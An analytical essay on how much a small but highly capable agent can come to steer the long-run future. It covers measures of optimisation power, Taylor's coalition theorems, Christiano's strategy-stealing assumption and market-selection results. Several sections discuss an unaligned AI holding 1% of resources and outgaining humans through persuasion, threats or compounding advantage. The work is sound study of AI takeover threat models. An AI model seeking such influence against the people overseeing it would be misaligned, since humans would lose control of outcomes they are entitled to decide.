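# Who steers the long-run future when power is distributed and agents differ in ability

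## Power, ability and control of the long-run future

An agent is anything that pursues outcomes, such as a person, firm, state or AI system. The long-run future is the state of the world after today's growth, conflict and bargaining have ended. Because agents start with unequal resources and use them with unequal skill, that future may reflect some agents' preferences much more than others'. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have all studied how far the present distribution of power determines the eventual outcome, mostly in separate literatures.

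Most of the difficulty in working out who decides what the future looks like appears in a simple case. One agent holds 1% of the world's resources, and many other agents hold the remaining 99%. The first agent is much better than any of the others at using its resources to get what it wants.

To work out who steers the long-run future, we need to distinguish three quantities. An agent's *share of power* is the fraction of currently usable resources and authority that it controls. Its *ability*, or optimisation capacity, is how effectively it turns given resources into the outcomes it prefers, including by prediction, planning and persuasion. Its *share of long-run control* is the fraction of the eventual outcome that its preferences determine.

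Take a block of 100 flats, with one vote and one annual fee per flat. One owner is a retired architect. She reads the building survey before anyone else does, works out that the roof will fail within three years, collects quotes, drafts a plan and spends her evenings talking to neighbours. Ten years later the building looks much as she wanted it to. She had 1% of the votes the whole time. An investor who owns eight flats and never comes to meetings had eight times her power and almost no effect, while an equally skilled architect who rents on the third floor had the ability and no vote to go with it. (The other 99 votes could have stopped her at any meeting. On a plan they disliked, they probably would have.)

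To put rough numbers on the 1% case, suppose an agent's influence on the future equals its resources times its ability, and its share of control is its share of the total influence. Suppose also that everyone in the 99% has an ability of 1. If the single agent's ability is also 1, it gets 1% of the control. If its ability is 10, it gets 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%. It needs an ability of 99 to get half the control, and 891 to get 90%. This formula is deliberately crude. It leaves out growth, fighting and deals, and ability may not work as a multiplier at all. But it shows that an agent with few resources can have a large advantage in ability and still get only a minor share of control, unless some further process amplifies the advantage.

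The shares of control also need not add up to 100%, because some of the future may not be determined by anyone's preferences. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, uses the rise of agriculture as an example. Farming produced more food per area of land than foraging, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Assadi argues that nobody chose this outcome and that most people probably would not have. If the long-run future is shaped in a similar way, the able agent and the other 99% can both lose control of it.

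### Two definitions of ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, proposed a measure of ability in *Optimization* (2008). It starts from an agent's preference ordering over possible outcomes. Count the outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it actually got, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The result is the chance that a random draw would have done as well. Taking the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal gives the agent's *optimisation power* in bits:

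optimisation power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

An agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes has hit a target of two in eight, which is 2 bits. Twenty bits is a target of about one in a million. The intuition behind this measure is that we can often predict what kind of result a capable agent will get without being able to predict its moves. Someone playing Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can be fairly sure of losing but has no idea what the final board will look like.

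*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, describes some of the measure's weaknesses. The measure uses only the order of outcomes, so the second best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Including the size of the differences is difficult because the scale of an agent's utilities is partly arbitrary. When outcomes are not equally likely to begin with, we also need a default distribution describing what would have happened without the agent. The choice of default determines how much credit the agent gets. A reader of the review gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and very hard in a desert, and thought that choosing the default was most of the problem.

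For the 1% case, a more important weakness is that raw bits do not separate ability from wealth. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's fuller statement of the idea, objected that wealth and power also let people reach goals that would otherwise be unlikely. (The commenter was evidently the economist Robin Hanson, judging by the reply.) Another reader, commenting on the original post, pointed out that if you ignore time and resources, the "best" method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky's remedy was to divide the bits by the resources used, and to define intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains.

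Dividing bits by resources is an improvement, but it can make agents with more resources look less able. Consider an agent with no skill, which tries options at random and keeps the best one. A thousand tries get it to roughly the top thousandth of outcomes, or about 10 bits. A million tries get it about 20 bits. Its method has not changed, yet its bits per try have fallen from 0.01 to 0.00002, a factor of 500. Simple division would therefore make the holders of the 99% look incompetent merely because they have more resources. It is safer to give two agents the same resources and see who does better, which is why the definition of ability above refers to *given* resources.

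Even that comparison depends on the agents' surroundings. One reader of *Optimization* said that he might put together a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island he would manage only a litter, or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and said this was one reason he wrote of optimisation processes instead of individual optimisers. So part of the 1% agent's apparent ability may come from the 99%, who run the suppliers, the universities and the power grid.

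The other well-known definition comes from two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed definitions from psychology and AI and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then made it formal. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, with total reward capped at 1. The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every computable environment, weighted and added up:

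Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

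This definition rewards breadth. Deep Blue plays superb chess and nothing else, so it scores very low, below a trivial program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Unlike the raw count of bits, the definition puts every agent into the same environments with the same available actions, so wealth outside the agent does not affect the comparison. But it does not adjust for what goes on inside the agent, and Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent is efficient or relies on a gigantic look-up table.

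The weights are the biggest problem because they heavily favor simple environments. Suppose there were only two environments, one of 5 bits and one of 15. The simple one would count 1,024 times as much. An agent with perfect reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one would score 0.0313, while an agent with 0.9 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one would score 0.0282. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the general objection that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones below that. The contests that decide the long-run future are presumably complex, so the formula would give them almost no weight.

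The measure also depends on which programming language, or more exactly which universal Turing machine, is used to measure the length of the programs. Legg and Hutter note that switching machines changes K by at most a constant. But K is in the exponent of the weight, so a ten-bit change in K changes the weight by a factor of about a thousand. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter, who co-wrote the original definition with Legg, concluded that this dependence makes Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the measure. K is also not computable, so nobody can work out an exact score for any agent. Yudkowsky concedes much the same about his own measure outside small formal domains.

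Both definitions help define ability, but neither provides a number for the ability of a state, a company or an AI laboratory. When someone making an argument about the long-run future supposes that one agent is "ten times abler" than another, they are assuming that figure, and it is worth asking what quantity it refers to.

### There may be no single ranking

Both measures put all agents on one scale. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on the long-run effects of AI, has warned that a single scale may not capture competitiveness, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. He gives the example of a shark that beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Yudkowsky mentions the same pattern in evolution, where versions of a gene can displace one another in a cycle, and says that a process going through such a cycle is not optimising anything.

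Suppose three agents form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They fight one pair at a time, and each loser drops out. If A and B fight first, A survives and then loses to C. If B and C fight first, B survives and then loses to A. If A and C fight first, C survives and then loses to B. The winner is always the agent that sat out the first fight, so the order of the fights determines the outcome and no agent's ability explains it.

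Researchers have studied how common rock-paper-scissors cycles are in games. The Elo system, the standard rating method in chess, gives each player one number and predicts results from the gap between two players' numbers, so it cannot represent cycles. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) simulated three players of rock-paper-scissors. When only rock and scissors were available, the results were close to a ranking, but the detailed win probabilities could still contain some intransitivity, so a cyclic component can be easy to miss. *JiangJun* (2023) examined real games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and also found non-transitive play. One of its methods records who beats whom in a table of ones and zeros, then multiplies the table by itself twice. Each diagonal entry of the result counts the three-step routes from a player back to the same player, which are rock-paper-scissors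 cycles.

*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, occur among players of StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, but that a ranking still seems to hold for many players. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes earlier work in which many real games resemble a spinning top, with many cycles among players of medium skill, few among weak players and fewer still among the strongest. If the same were true in the wider world, a cycle could change who wins between near equals, but a very large lead in ability would usually still be an advantage.

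The result from these games may well not carry over to politics and war. The games have fixed rules and roughly equal starting positions, and players can't choose which contest they enter. In politics and war, agents spend much of their effort on choosing where to compete, and an agent with any foresight avoids contests where it is weak. So "the better optimiser" in the 1% case is best read as better across most of the contests that matter, though the others may find one where it is weak and force it to compete there.

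### Where the question came from

In work from 1998, which Assadi cites, Hanson considered settlers spreading through space without coordinating. Those who spend resources on anything besides copying themselves and claiming more space gradually lose out to those who do not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about similar competitive pressures, and gave the name *singleton* to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a world government or one very powerful AI system. More generally, a world is *unipolar* if one agent can settle outcomes alone, and *multipolar* if several agents cannot overrule one another. A multipolar world can become unipolar if someone gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead big enough to overpower all the others together.

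Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked what happens to each group's share of *flexible influence*, meaning influence whose use can be decided later, such as money or computing power. Money already spent on a cathedral is no longer flexible. He started from the idea that a group can copy any strategy that serves a rival of similar size, whatever the two groups value, so its share need not shrink.

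Two features of a multipolar world affect whether the 1% agent can get ahead. One is the *offence-defence balance*, the cost of an attack relative to the cost of defending against it. If a dollar of defence stops ten dollars of attack, the 99% have little to fear from a clever 1% agent, and that agent has less to fear from them. The other is *coordination*, the ability of separate agents to agree on a plan and keep to it. Assadi treats strong coordination, strong defensive advantage and world government as the three things that could each, in principle, stop competitive pressure from determining the future for everyone.

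The possible results for the agent with 1% fall into three broad groups. It may end up with about 1% of the control, because the others can match whatever it does or hire help as good as its own. It may end up with more if its greater skill lets it compound its resources, win fights or get better terms in bargains. Or the others may restrain it. They have the resources to do this, since they hold the other 99%, but they would also need to see the problem in time and agree on who contributes what to dealing with it.

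## Why equally able agents would keep their shares

By the simplest argument, an agent with 1% of the world's resources will end up with about 1% of the control because everyone else can copy it. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on AI risk, gives the example of a hedge fund with $1 million that accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. The fund's manager worries that the competitor will grow faster, but can split the remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000 and have each one invest the way the competitor does. All ten funds then have about the same expected return, so the nine together should keep 90% of the money, however clever the competitor is.

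Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved the formal version of this argument in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Paul Christiano later started from her result in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

### Taylor's theorem

Taylor's game has n players, who all choose an action from the same list at the same time. The result also depends on a fact about the world, X, which the players may not know. Each player receives a nonnegative share, and the shares add up to 1, so the game is *unit-sum*. It is also *symmetric*, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares and everyone else's share stays the same.

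Each player belongs to one coalition. A coalition's *policy* is a joint plan for its members, and it can depend on chance, such as "toss a coin, then all play left on heads and right on tails".

Taylor's Theorem 2 applies to a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. Given the other players' policies, the coalition has a policy that gets it at least (k−1)/k of the shares on average, whatever X turns out to be.

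To prove this, we can treat everyone outside the majority as a single rival. The rival has at most 1/k of the players, so the majority can form k−1 groups of the rival's size. Any members left over can do whatever they like. Each group follows the rival's policy with its own coin tosses. Counting the rival, k groups now have the same size and policy, so by symmetry they all expect the same share. These shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the rival expects at most 1/k and the majority gets the rest.

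In a game with k = 100 and 1,000 players, the rival has 10 players and the majority has 990, enough for 99 groups of 10. Each of the 100 groups expects 1%, so the majority expects 99%.

The majority can copy the rival's bet on X without knowing anything about X. Suppose X is whether fusion power will ever be cheap, and the rival has good private reasons for betting that it will. The 99 groups in the majority can make the same bet without knowing those reasons, and all 100 groups then win or lose together.

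### How a majority can get less than its share

The theorem gives a weaker guarantee when the rival is larger. A coalition with 60% of the players is guaranteed only half of the shares, because it meets the condition for k = 2 but not for k = 3, which would require two thirds of the players. A reply to Taylor's post gave a five-player game in which no strategy can get such a coalition the full 60% of the shares.

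Each of the five players picks red or blue. Those who picked the more common colour pay $1 each, and those who picked the rarer colour divide the money equally. (If everyone picks the same colour, nobody pays.) Two players form a pair, and one picks red while the other picks blue. The remaining three form a trio, which has only two kinds of reply:

- If all three pick blue, four blue players pay $1 each to the one red player, who belongs to the pair. The pair gains $4 and pays $1, so it ends up $3 ahead.
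- If two pick blue and one picks red, three blue players pay $1 each and the two red players get $1.50 each. The pair ends up $0.50 ahead and the trio $0.50 behind.

Swapping the colours changes nothing, so the trio's best result is a loss of $0.50. Adding 1 to each player's result and dividing by 5 converts this into a unit-sum game. The trio's share is then (3 − 0.5)/5, or half, although it makes up 60% of the players.

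The same trick works with m colours, where a rival coalition of m players picks one each. A majority of 2m − 1 players can again get no more than half. This majority is 19 players out of 29 (65.5%) with ten colours, and 199 out of 299 (66.6%) with a hundred. With one more player, the majority would be exactly two thirds of the players, and it could form two full copies of the rival coalition and secure two thirds of the shares. Taylor's bound is therefore *sharp*, meaning that nobody can improve it without further assumptions about the game.

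The majority is at a disadvantage because it has leftover players, not because it is large. Two members of the trio can copy the pair, but the third has no partner and loses money whatever colour they pick. With two colours and seven players, a coalition of four splits evenly and comes out ahead of a coalition of three, because the smaller coalition now has the leftover player.

Leftover players hardly matter in the 1% case. If the rival has 7 players out of 1,000, the other 993 can form 141 groups of 7, with 6 players left over. Counting the rival's own group, there are 142 groups of equal size, so the rival can expect at most 1/142 of the shares. That is about 0.704%, compared with the 0.7% of players it starts with.

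A minority has no similar protection. Taylor's Theorem 1 shows that in some symmetric games any majority can take almost everything. For example, suppose 101 players each pick a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize equally. A coalition of 51 picks a number at random, keeps it secret and has every member play it. Each outsider has a one in a thousand chance of guessing the number, and would get less than 2% of the prize even then. The coalition therefore expects over 99.9% of the prize with about half of the players. Taylor's theorems limit how much the 1% agent can gain if the others copy it, but they don't guarantee that it keeps its 1%.

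### What the proof takes for granted

The proof relies on equal ability for its symmetry, in which swapping actions also swaps shares. This symmetry would fail if the rival's players got ten times as much out of the same action. Under the crude formula from the previous section, a rival with an ability of 10 would still get about 9%, even if 99 groups copied it. Copying would not recover the extra 8 percentage points for the majority, because the rival carries out the same moves better.

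The majority also has to know the rival's policy before it chooses its own. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* distinguishes two problems. People may be unable to work out what the rival is doing, for instance because a competing fund hides its methods, or they may understand the rival's policy but be unable to carry it out themselves. For example, a human can know that the Go program AlphaGo searches through huge numbers of possible moves but cannot do the same in their head.

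Detailed knowledge of a competitor's strategy can partly make up for a lack of skill in copying it. Someone with a competitor's source code and data can run its trading model without being a good engineer, but if they know only that the competitor "does whatever makes the most money", they have to be as skilled as the competitor to use that description. An able agent can therefore protect its lead by keeping the details secret, even when everybody knows roughly what it is doing.

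Another difficulty is that every player in Taylor's game has the same list of actions, while a real agent's options depend on where it is and what it owns. A landlocked state cannot copy a neighbour that builds a port. Taylor suggested reading an "action" as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. The landlocked state might then copy the reasoning that led to the port and build a railway instead. She left open how an agent would infer that reasoning from another's behaviour. The players also move simultaneously, so the proof does not cover a plan that works only for whoever acts first.

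The theorem still holds when an investment gets crowded. If 99 groups copy a rival's clever investment, its price rises and the profits may disappear, but they disappear for the rival too. The shares stay equal, even though everyone is worse off than the rival would have been had it invested alone.

The 99 groups of ten do not need to coordinate with one another either. Each only has to coordinate its own members as well as the rival does. That is a much weaker requirement than coordinating all 990 players, but 990 individuals with no organisation would not meet it.

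### Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano applied the argument to a world in which humans control 99% of the resources and an *unaligned* AI, one with goals people do not share, controls 1%. He assumed that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. He specified *flexible* influence because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run.

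The name comes from an older argument in game theory. In some symmetric two-player games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Christiano's version is much looser, with many agents, no fixed rules and no clear winner.

His case for treating it as a default starts from the two things he thinks decide the long-term outcome: which outcomes are possible, and how much weight each set of preferences has in choosing among them. He thinks present decisions barely affect which outcomes are possible, because they might speed up or delay the settlement of space by decades, while astronomical events take place over millions of millennia. So apart from causing extinction, people today mostly affect the future by changing the weights. He also expects agents with different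 preferences to move towards *efficient* outcomes, where no change is left that everyone would prefer, though he concedes that bargaining could fail.

Resources are one of the main sources of weight, and agents with very different values gather them in much the same way. An AI working for humans could follow an unaligned AI's business plan exactly and pay the profits into a different bank account. Taylor's earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, quotes Christiano's related point that we can compare how effectively agents pursue different values because many of those values share the same intermediate goals.

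Some strategies are harder to copy. An agent might favour partners who share its values, which another agent can do equally well only if its own values are at least as common. As Christiano notes, a majority can therefore copy a minority but not the reverse. An agent might also exploit obscure parliamentary rules that happen to favour its cause. Its opponents cannot copy this, but they may be able to replace the parliament with one that favours no one's values. Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption and is not sure that it holds even for whole groups.

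*The strategy-stealing assumption* then lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The table sorts them by topic and gives Christiano's view of how serious each one is.

| Concerns | Possible failure | Why others could not match the strategy | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI alignment | People may know how to build smart AI, but not AI that pursues their goals | The most important failure |
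| Ability | Other alignment problems | Institutions may work better when they serve some values than others | A real problem, but less worrying than AI alignment |
| Values | Value drift over generations | People with very specific preferences cannot make later generations share them | The most important failure historically, but not a great worry |
| Values | Asymmetric persuasion | A simple ideology may win people over more easily than subtle values | More important than fragility |
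| Values | Recklessness | Agents who do not mind the world being destroyed can take risks that others will not | Not a big deal, though technology could change that |
| Values | Other preferences | People also care about things besides long-run influence | Probably small, but he is not confident |
| Vulnerability | Human fragility | A rival can threaten the people whom an aligned AI has to keep alive | Storing people to revive later would work, but most would hate it |
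| Vulnerability | Persuasion as fragility | A rival can change what a person wants, and so what that person's AI does | Potentially a huge liability; isolation helps, at a high cost |
| Bargaining | Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority may be able to make threats that the majority cannot | No strong view; could be a big deal |
| Bargaining | Short-term unity and coordination | Agents with explicit, simple values may find it easier to work together | Probably not a big problem |
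| None clearly | Simulations | Influence over simulated civilisations might change which strategies are best | No obvious reason for the assumption to fail |

None of the eleven items on Christiano's list is simply that one agent is cleverer than everyone else. He hopes the majority can have AI as capable as the rival's, so a lead in ability appears mainly where alignment problems stop people from using such AI for their own ends. The list therefore omits the most important case for a world of people or states with permanently unequal talent.

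An agent can also gain share without being any better at planning. Under "other preferences" in his list, Christiano imagines that the AI uses all its resources to influence the future while humans use a tenth of theirs. The AI's 1 unit then competes with 9.9 units from humans, and it gets about 9% of the influence. Being ten times as able gives nearly the same gain in the crude formula, so someone who saw only the result could easily conclude that the AI was better at planning when it had only used a larger fraction of its resources.

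Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might even recover by taxing savers. Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment and whom Christiano credits for two of the eleven failures, replied in the comments on the post that this was too glib. Losing a large share even once could waste much of the value of the future if people would, on reflection, give the long term much more weight than they do now. The advantage also may not stay one-time. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI systems that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned system gives some resources to humans, while a misaligned one keeps them for its own goal. In that model, a single insufficiently aligned AI with resources is enough to push the human share down to a baseline level or below. Both this result and Christiano's more reassuring answer depend on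 how resources are assumed to grow.

He thinks strategy-stealing "isn't really true", but considers it a good enough approximation to act on while studying the failures one at a time. This seems reasonable for organising the problem, because anyone who predicts that a small group will take over has to explain what it can do that the others cannot. The approximation is much weaker as a forecast, because at least one of the eleven possible failures could matter even if none is likely on its own, and several could favour the same agent.

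A newsletter writer, in a summary posted under the article, agreed that humans would probably keep 99% if they had solved alignment, held 99% of the resources and were not fighting among themselves. The writer was less sure how the world would reach that position, since the usual worry is that people fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway, leaving unaligned AI with most of the resources. Christiano thinks a large majority could stop the minority outright instead of copying it.

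### Attempts to make the assumption precise

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, tried to turn the assumption into a property that a single AI system could have. His definition, in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), builds on Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power in bits. It uses a *quantilizer*, an imaginary system that ranks all possible actions by how well they serve some goal and picks at random from the top fraction q (the best 10% if q = 0.1).

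An AI system's power for a given goal can be measured in bits as −log₂ q, where q is the smallest value at which the quantilizer does at least as well as the system. Hubinger calls a training procedure compatible with strategy-stealing if the systems it produces have nearly the same power for every goal in some chosen set, meaning that the standard deviation across those goals is small.

Suppose one procedure produces systems with 10 bits for making money and 3 bits for improving the world in ways that are hard to measure, which gives a standard deviation of 3.5. A second procedure produces systems with 4 bits for each goal, so its standard deviation is zero. Only the second is compatible, even though it is far worse at making money and barely better at the other goal.

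Hubinger's example is an AI that sincerely tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells it. Pichai wants Google to make money, and presumably also wants his family to be safe and the world to go well. If the AI is much better at making money than at serving the other two goals, he may give it more and more resources because it earns so much, or because competitors with similar systems leave him little choice. His other values then lose influence, even though nobody has disobeyed him. Control shifts among the values of one person, which can happen even in a unipolar world with no rival to copy.

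The definition has technical problems. It needs a starting distribution over actions, and Hubinger suggests one that gives simpler policies more weight. One commenter pointed out that in a very simple universe, someone could write a trillion-page policy in a prominent place and make it "simple". Another noted that a training algorithm might work equally well for every goal, yet the number of bits could still differ between goals only because some take longer to describe. Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for this. The number of bits can also be undefined, for instance if the best 0.1% of actions are all equally good.

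Even a corrected version would cover only part of the table. An AI that serves all goals equally well deals with the failures under "ability" that come from AI itself, but it doesn't help people whom a rival can poison, persuade or threaten. The definition also doesn't specify how many resources each goal starts with. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a post written under Hubinger's mentorship, tries to separate the meanings the term had acquired by then. Taylor proved her version only for symmetric games with a fixed total, so anyone who cites "strategy-stealing" as a theorem should specify which version they mean.

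### Premise or goal

Wei Dai raised a more basic question about the word "assumption". He expected it to mean a proposition from which Christiano would derive consequences, but Christiano seemed to be recommending that researchers work to *make* it true. Dai thought this goal sensible only if matching the rival's influence would get people most of what they really want, and if making the match possible is not too hard. Otherwise it might be better to seek a lead large enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising, or to get governments to coordinate on preventing it.

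Christiano answered that he had meant strategy-stealing as a premise. He wanted to be able to argue that if it held, a particular alignment method would lead to an acceptable outcome. He said he would welcome a separate name for the research goal.

Dai then pointed out that the assumption is also ambiguous between two senses. The narrow sense is only about capturing a similar amount of flexible influence. People, including Dai by his own account, sometimes use a stronger sense, in which that influence also leads to a good outcome. Taylor's theorem supports at most the narrow sense. A majority could keep 99% of the world's flexible influence and still use it badly, for example by handing it to an AI that, in Christiano's words, "seemed like a good idea at the time". Dai also questioned whether an AI that defers to its user's short-term wishes could match a rival's long-term planning at all.

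## How foresight and patience accumulate resources

The players in Taylor's game move only once, but real agents invest, see what happens and invest again, so a small advantage can compound even if nobody takes anything by force. An agent with better foresight makes fewer bad investments, and a more patient agent spends less of what it has. Economists have worked out fairly precisely how much an agent that starts with 1% of the resources can gain from either advantage.

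### The market selection hypothesis

The idea that markets move wealth towards good decision-makers goes back to the economists Armen Alchian, in 1950, and Milton Friedman, in 1953, who were both writing about firms. Alchian argued that firms survive by making profits, whether through skill or luck, and that they only have to do better than their actual competitors. Friedman thought this selection helped to justify economists' assumption that firms maximise profits. According to the *market selection hypothesis*, which extends the argument to investors, those with accurate beliefs gain wealth at the expense of the rest until their beliefs set prices.

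The argument is shaky for firms. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps so little in reserve that a run of losses can bankrupt it. In Blume and Easley's own earlier work, inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones, because a firm's profitability depends on prices, which change as capital moves between firms.

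The results for investors are stronger. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone saves by the same rule, the investors who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. If nobody invests that way, the winners may not be the best predictors. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, built on this work by letting people choose how much to save, and found that accurate predictors drive out the others among equally patient people. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this finding to economies with *complete markets*, where people can trade claims on every possible event at every future date. Only patience and the accuracy of beliefs determine who survives in those economies.

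### An agent with 1% that predicts better

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in each round. An agent with 1% of the wealth knows this, while everyone else believes the chance is 50%. They all bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, so they split their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. The first agent puts 60% on "yes" and the others put 50%.

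Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, show that the price in such a market is the average belief, weighted by wealth. A claim that pays $1 if the event happens therefore costs 50.1 cents at first. If the event happens, the better predictor's wealth relative to the others' rises by 20%, because 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If it does not, that relative wealth falls by 20%, because 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average change in its logarithm is

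0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201

The better predictor's relative wealth compounds at about 2% per bet. To get from 1% of the wealth to parity, it must multiply its relative wealth by 99, and ln 99 is about 4.595, so it needs about 228 bets. Another 228 would take it to 99%. Luck still matters a great deal. After the first 228 bets, the better predictor has roughly a two in three chance of holding between 5% and 95% of the wealth, and about a 6% chance of holding less than the 1% it started with.

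The calculation also assumes that the other 99% keep making the same mistake. The table changes that assumption.

| What everyone else believes | Average log gain per bet | Bets from 1% to parity |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is 50% | 0.0201 | 228 |
| The chance is 55% | 0.0051 | About 900 |
| The chance is 59% | 0.0002 | About 22,000 |
| At first, every chance is equally likely; then they learn from results | Shrinks with each bet | About 40,000 |

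Halving the size of the others' mistake makes the process about four times slower. It slows even more if the others learn. Against rivals who know nothing at the start but update correctly after every round, the better predictor would typically have only about 7% after 228 bets, and most of its gain would come early.

The others may not even need to wait for results. When the better predictor bets, it moves the price, and anyone who understands this can infer part of what it knows. This is a kind of strategy-stealing in which the copier sees only the strategy's effect on prices. Blume and Easley note in their survey that superior information is worth nothing if prices reveal everything. They also cite a model in which informed investors have to pay for their information and uninformed investors never disappear.

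### Patience against accuracy

*The Market Organism* combines the two advantages into a single number, the *survival index*:

survival index = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β is the *discount factor*, the weight an agent gives to the next period compared with this one. In the betting example, it is also the fraction of wealth an agent keeps each round instead of consuming. The sum over all possible outcomes is the *relative entropy* of the agent's beliefs, which measures their error. For each outcome, p is the true probability and q is the probability the agent believes. If an agent believes 50% when the truth is 60%, the relative entropy is 0.0201, as before. Any agent whose index is below the highest in the market eventually *vanishes*, meaning its consumption falls towards zero.

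An agent can make up for bad predictions by spending less. Suppose the agent with 1% of the wealth wrongly believes the chance is 50% but keeps 99% of its wealth each round, while everyone else knows the chance is 60% but keeps only 96%. The first agent's index is about −0.030 and the others' is about −0.041, so the worse predictor holds half the wealth after about 432 bets and eventually owns nearly everything. Prices then settle at its mistaken belief. Someone looking only at the outcome might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was the better forecaster.

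If several agents with different beliefs tie for the highest index, their shares may never settle. Blume and Easley show that some of them swing forever between consuming almost everything and almost nothing.

The losers give up their wealth voluntarily. An agent with wrong beliefs sells its rivals claims on long-run histories that it thinks are practically impossible. An impatient agent sells future consumption for present consumption at a price it considers fair. The impatient agent gets what it wanted, but the mistaken one would have chosen differently if it had known the odds. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, use a new measure of welfare to argue that restrictions such as borrowing limits can be worth having when people's beliefs differ.

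### When the worse predictor survives

The survival result is much less secure in *incomplete* markets, where people cannot trade claims on everything. Blume and Easley give examples in which investors with mistaken beliefs prevail. In one, some investors are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Rational investors see that the asset is now a poor way to save, so they consume more today. The optimists save too much because of their mistake and end up with the wealth.

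This limit seems especially important for the long-run future, because most of the relevant markets do not exist. Someone can buy shares in a robotics company, but nobody sells insurance against a particular form of government in 2150, so an agent who correctly foresees that government may have no way to profit from the prediction.

Attitudes to risk matter only in some versions of the theory. Maximising expected log wealth, the *Kelly rule*, gives the fastest long-run growth in repeated bets. If a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each bet at even odds, staking 20% of their wealth each time, as the Kelly rule prescribes, gives compound growth of about 2% per bet. Staking 40% doubles the expected gain from 4% to 8% per bet, but the typical gambler's wealth shrinks by about a quarter of a percent each time, because a few very lucky gamblers raise the average while most go broke.

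In the 1992 model, where saving follows a fixed rule, a rational investor who takes too much or too little risk can lose to an irrational one. When markets are complete and people choose their own saving, attitudes to risk no longer affect survival, as long as total resources stay within bounds. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that market selection holds if either total resources or people's relative aversion to risk is bounded, and that the result cannot be extended much further. *The Market Organism* likewise warns that its conclusions may fail if total resources grow too quickly. An AI-driven economy might well grow that quickly, so applying the survival index to one requires checking this assumption first.

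### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's result

Patience can affect who accumulates resources even when everyone predicts equally well. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that society would end up divided between "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed a version of this. In his model's only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

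Suppose one household needs a return of at least 3% a year to make saving worthwhile, and another needs 5%. At an interest rate of 4%, the patient household saves and the impatient one runs down its wealth. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less to output, so the interest rate falls. The patient household stops adding to its savings only when the rate reaches 3%. At that rate, the impatient household keeps spending more than it earns until it has nothing left and nobody will lend to it.

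In this model, the most patient agent ends up with all the capital, even if it starts with 1% of it and is only slightly more patient than the others. If the second household needed only 3.1%, it would still lose all its capital, but more slowly.

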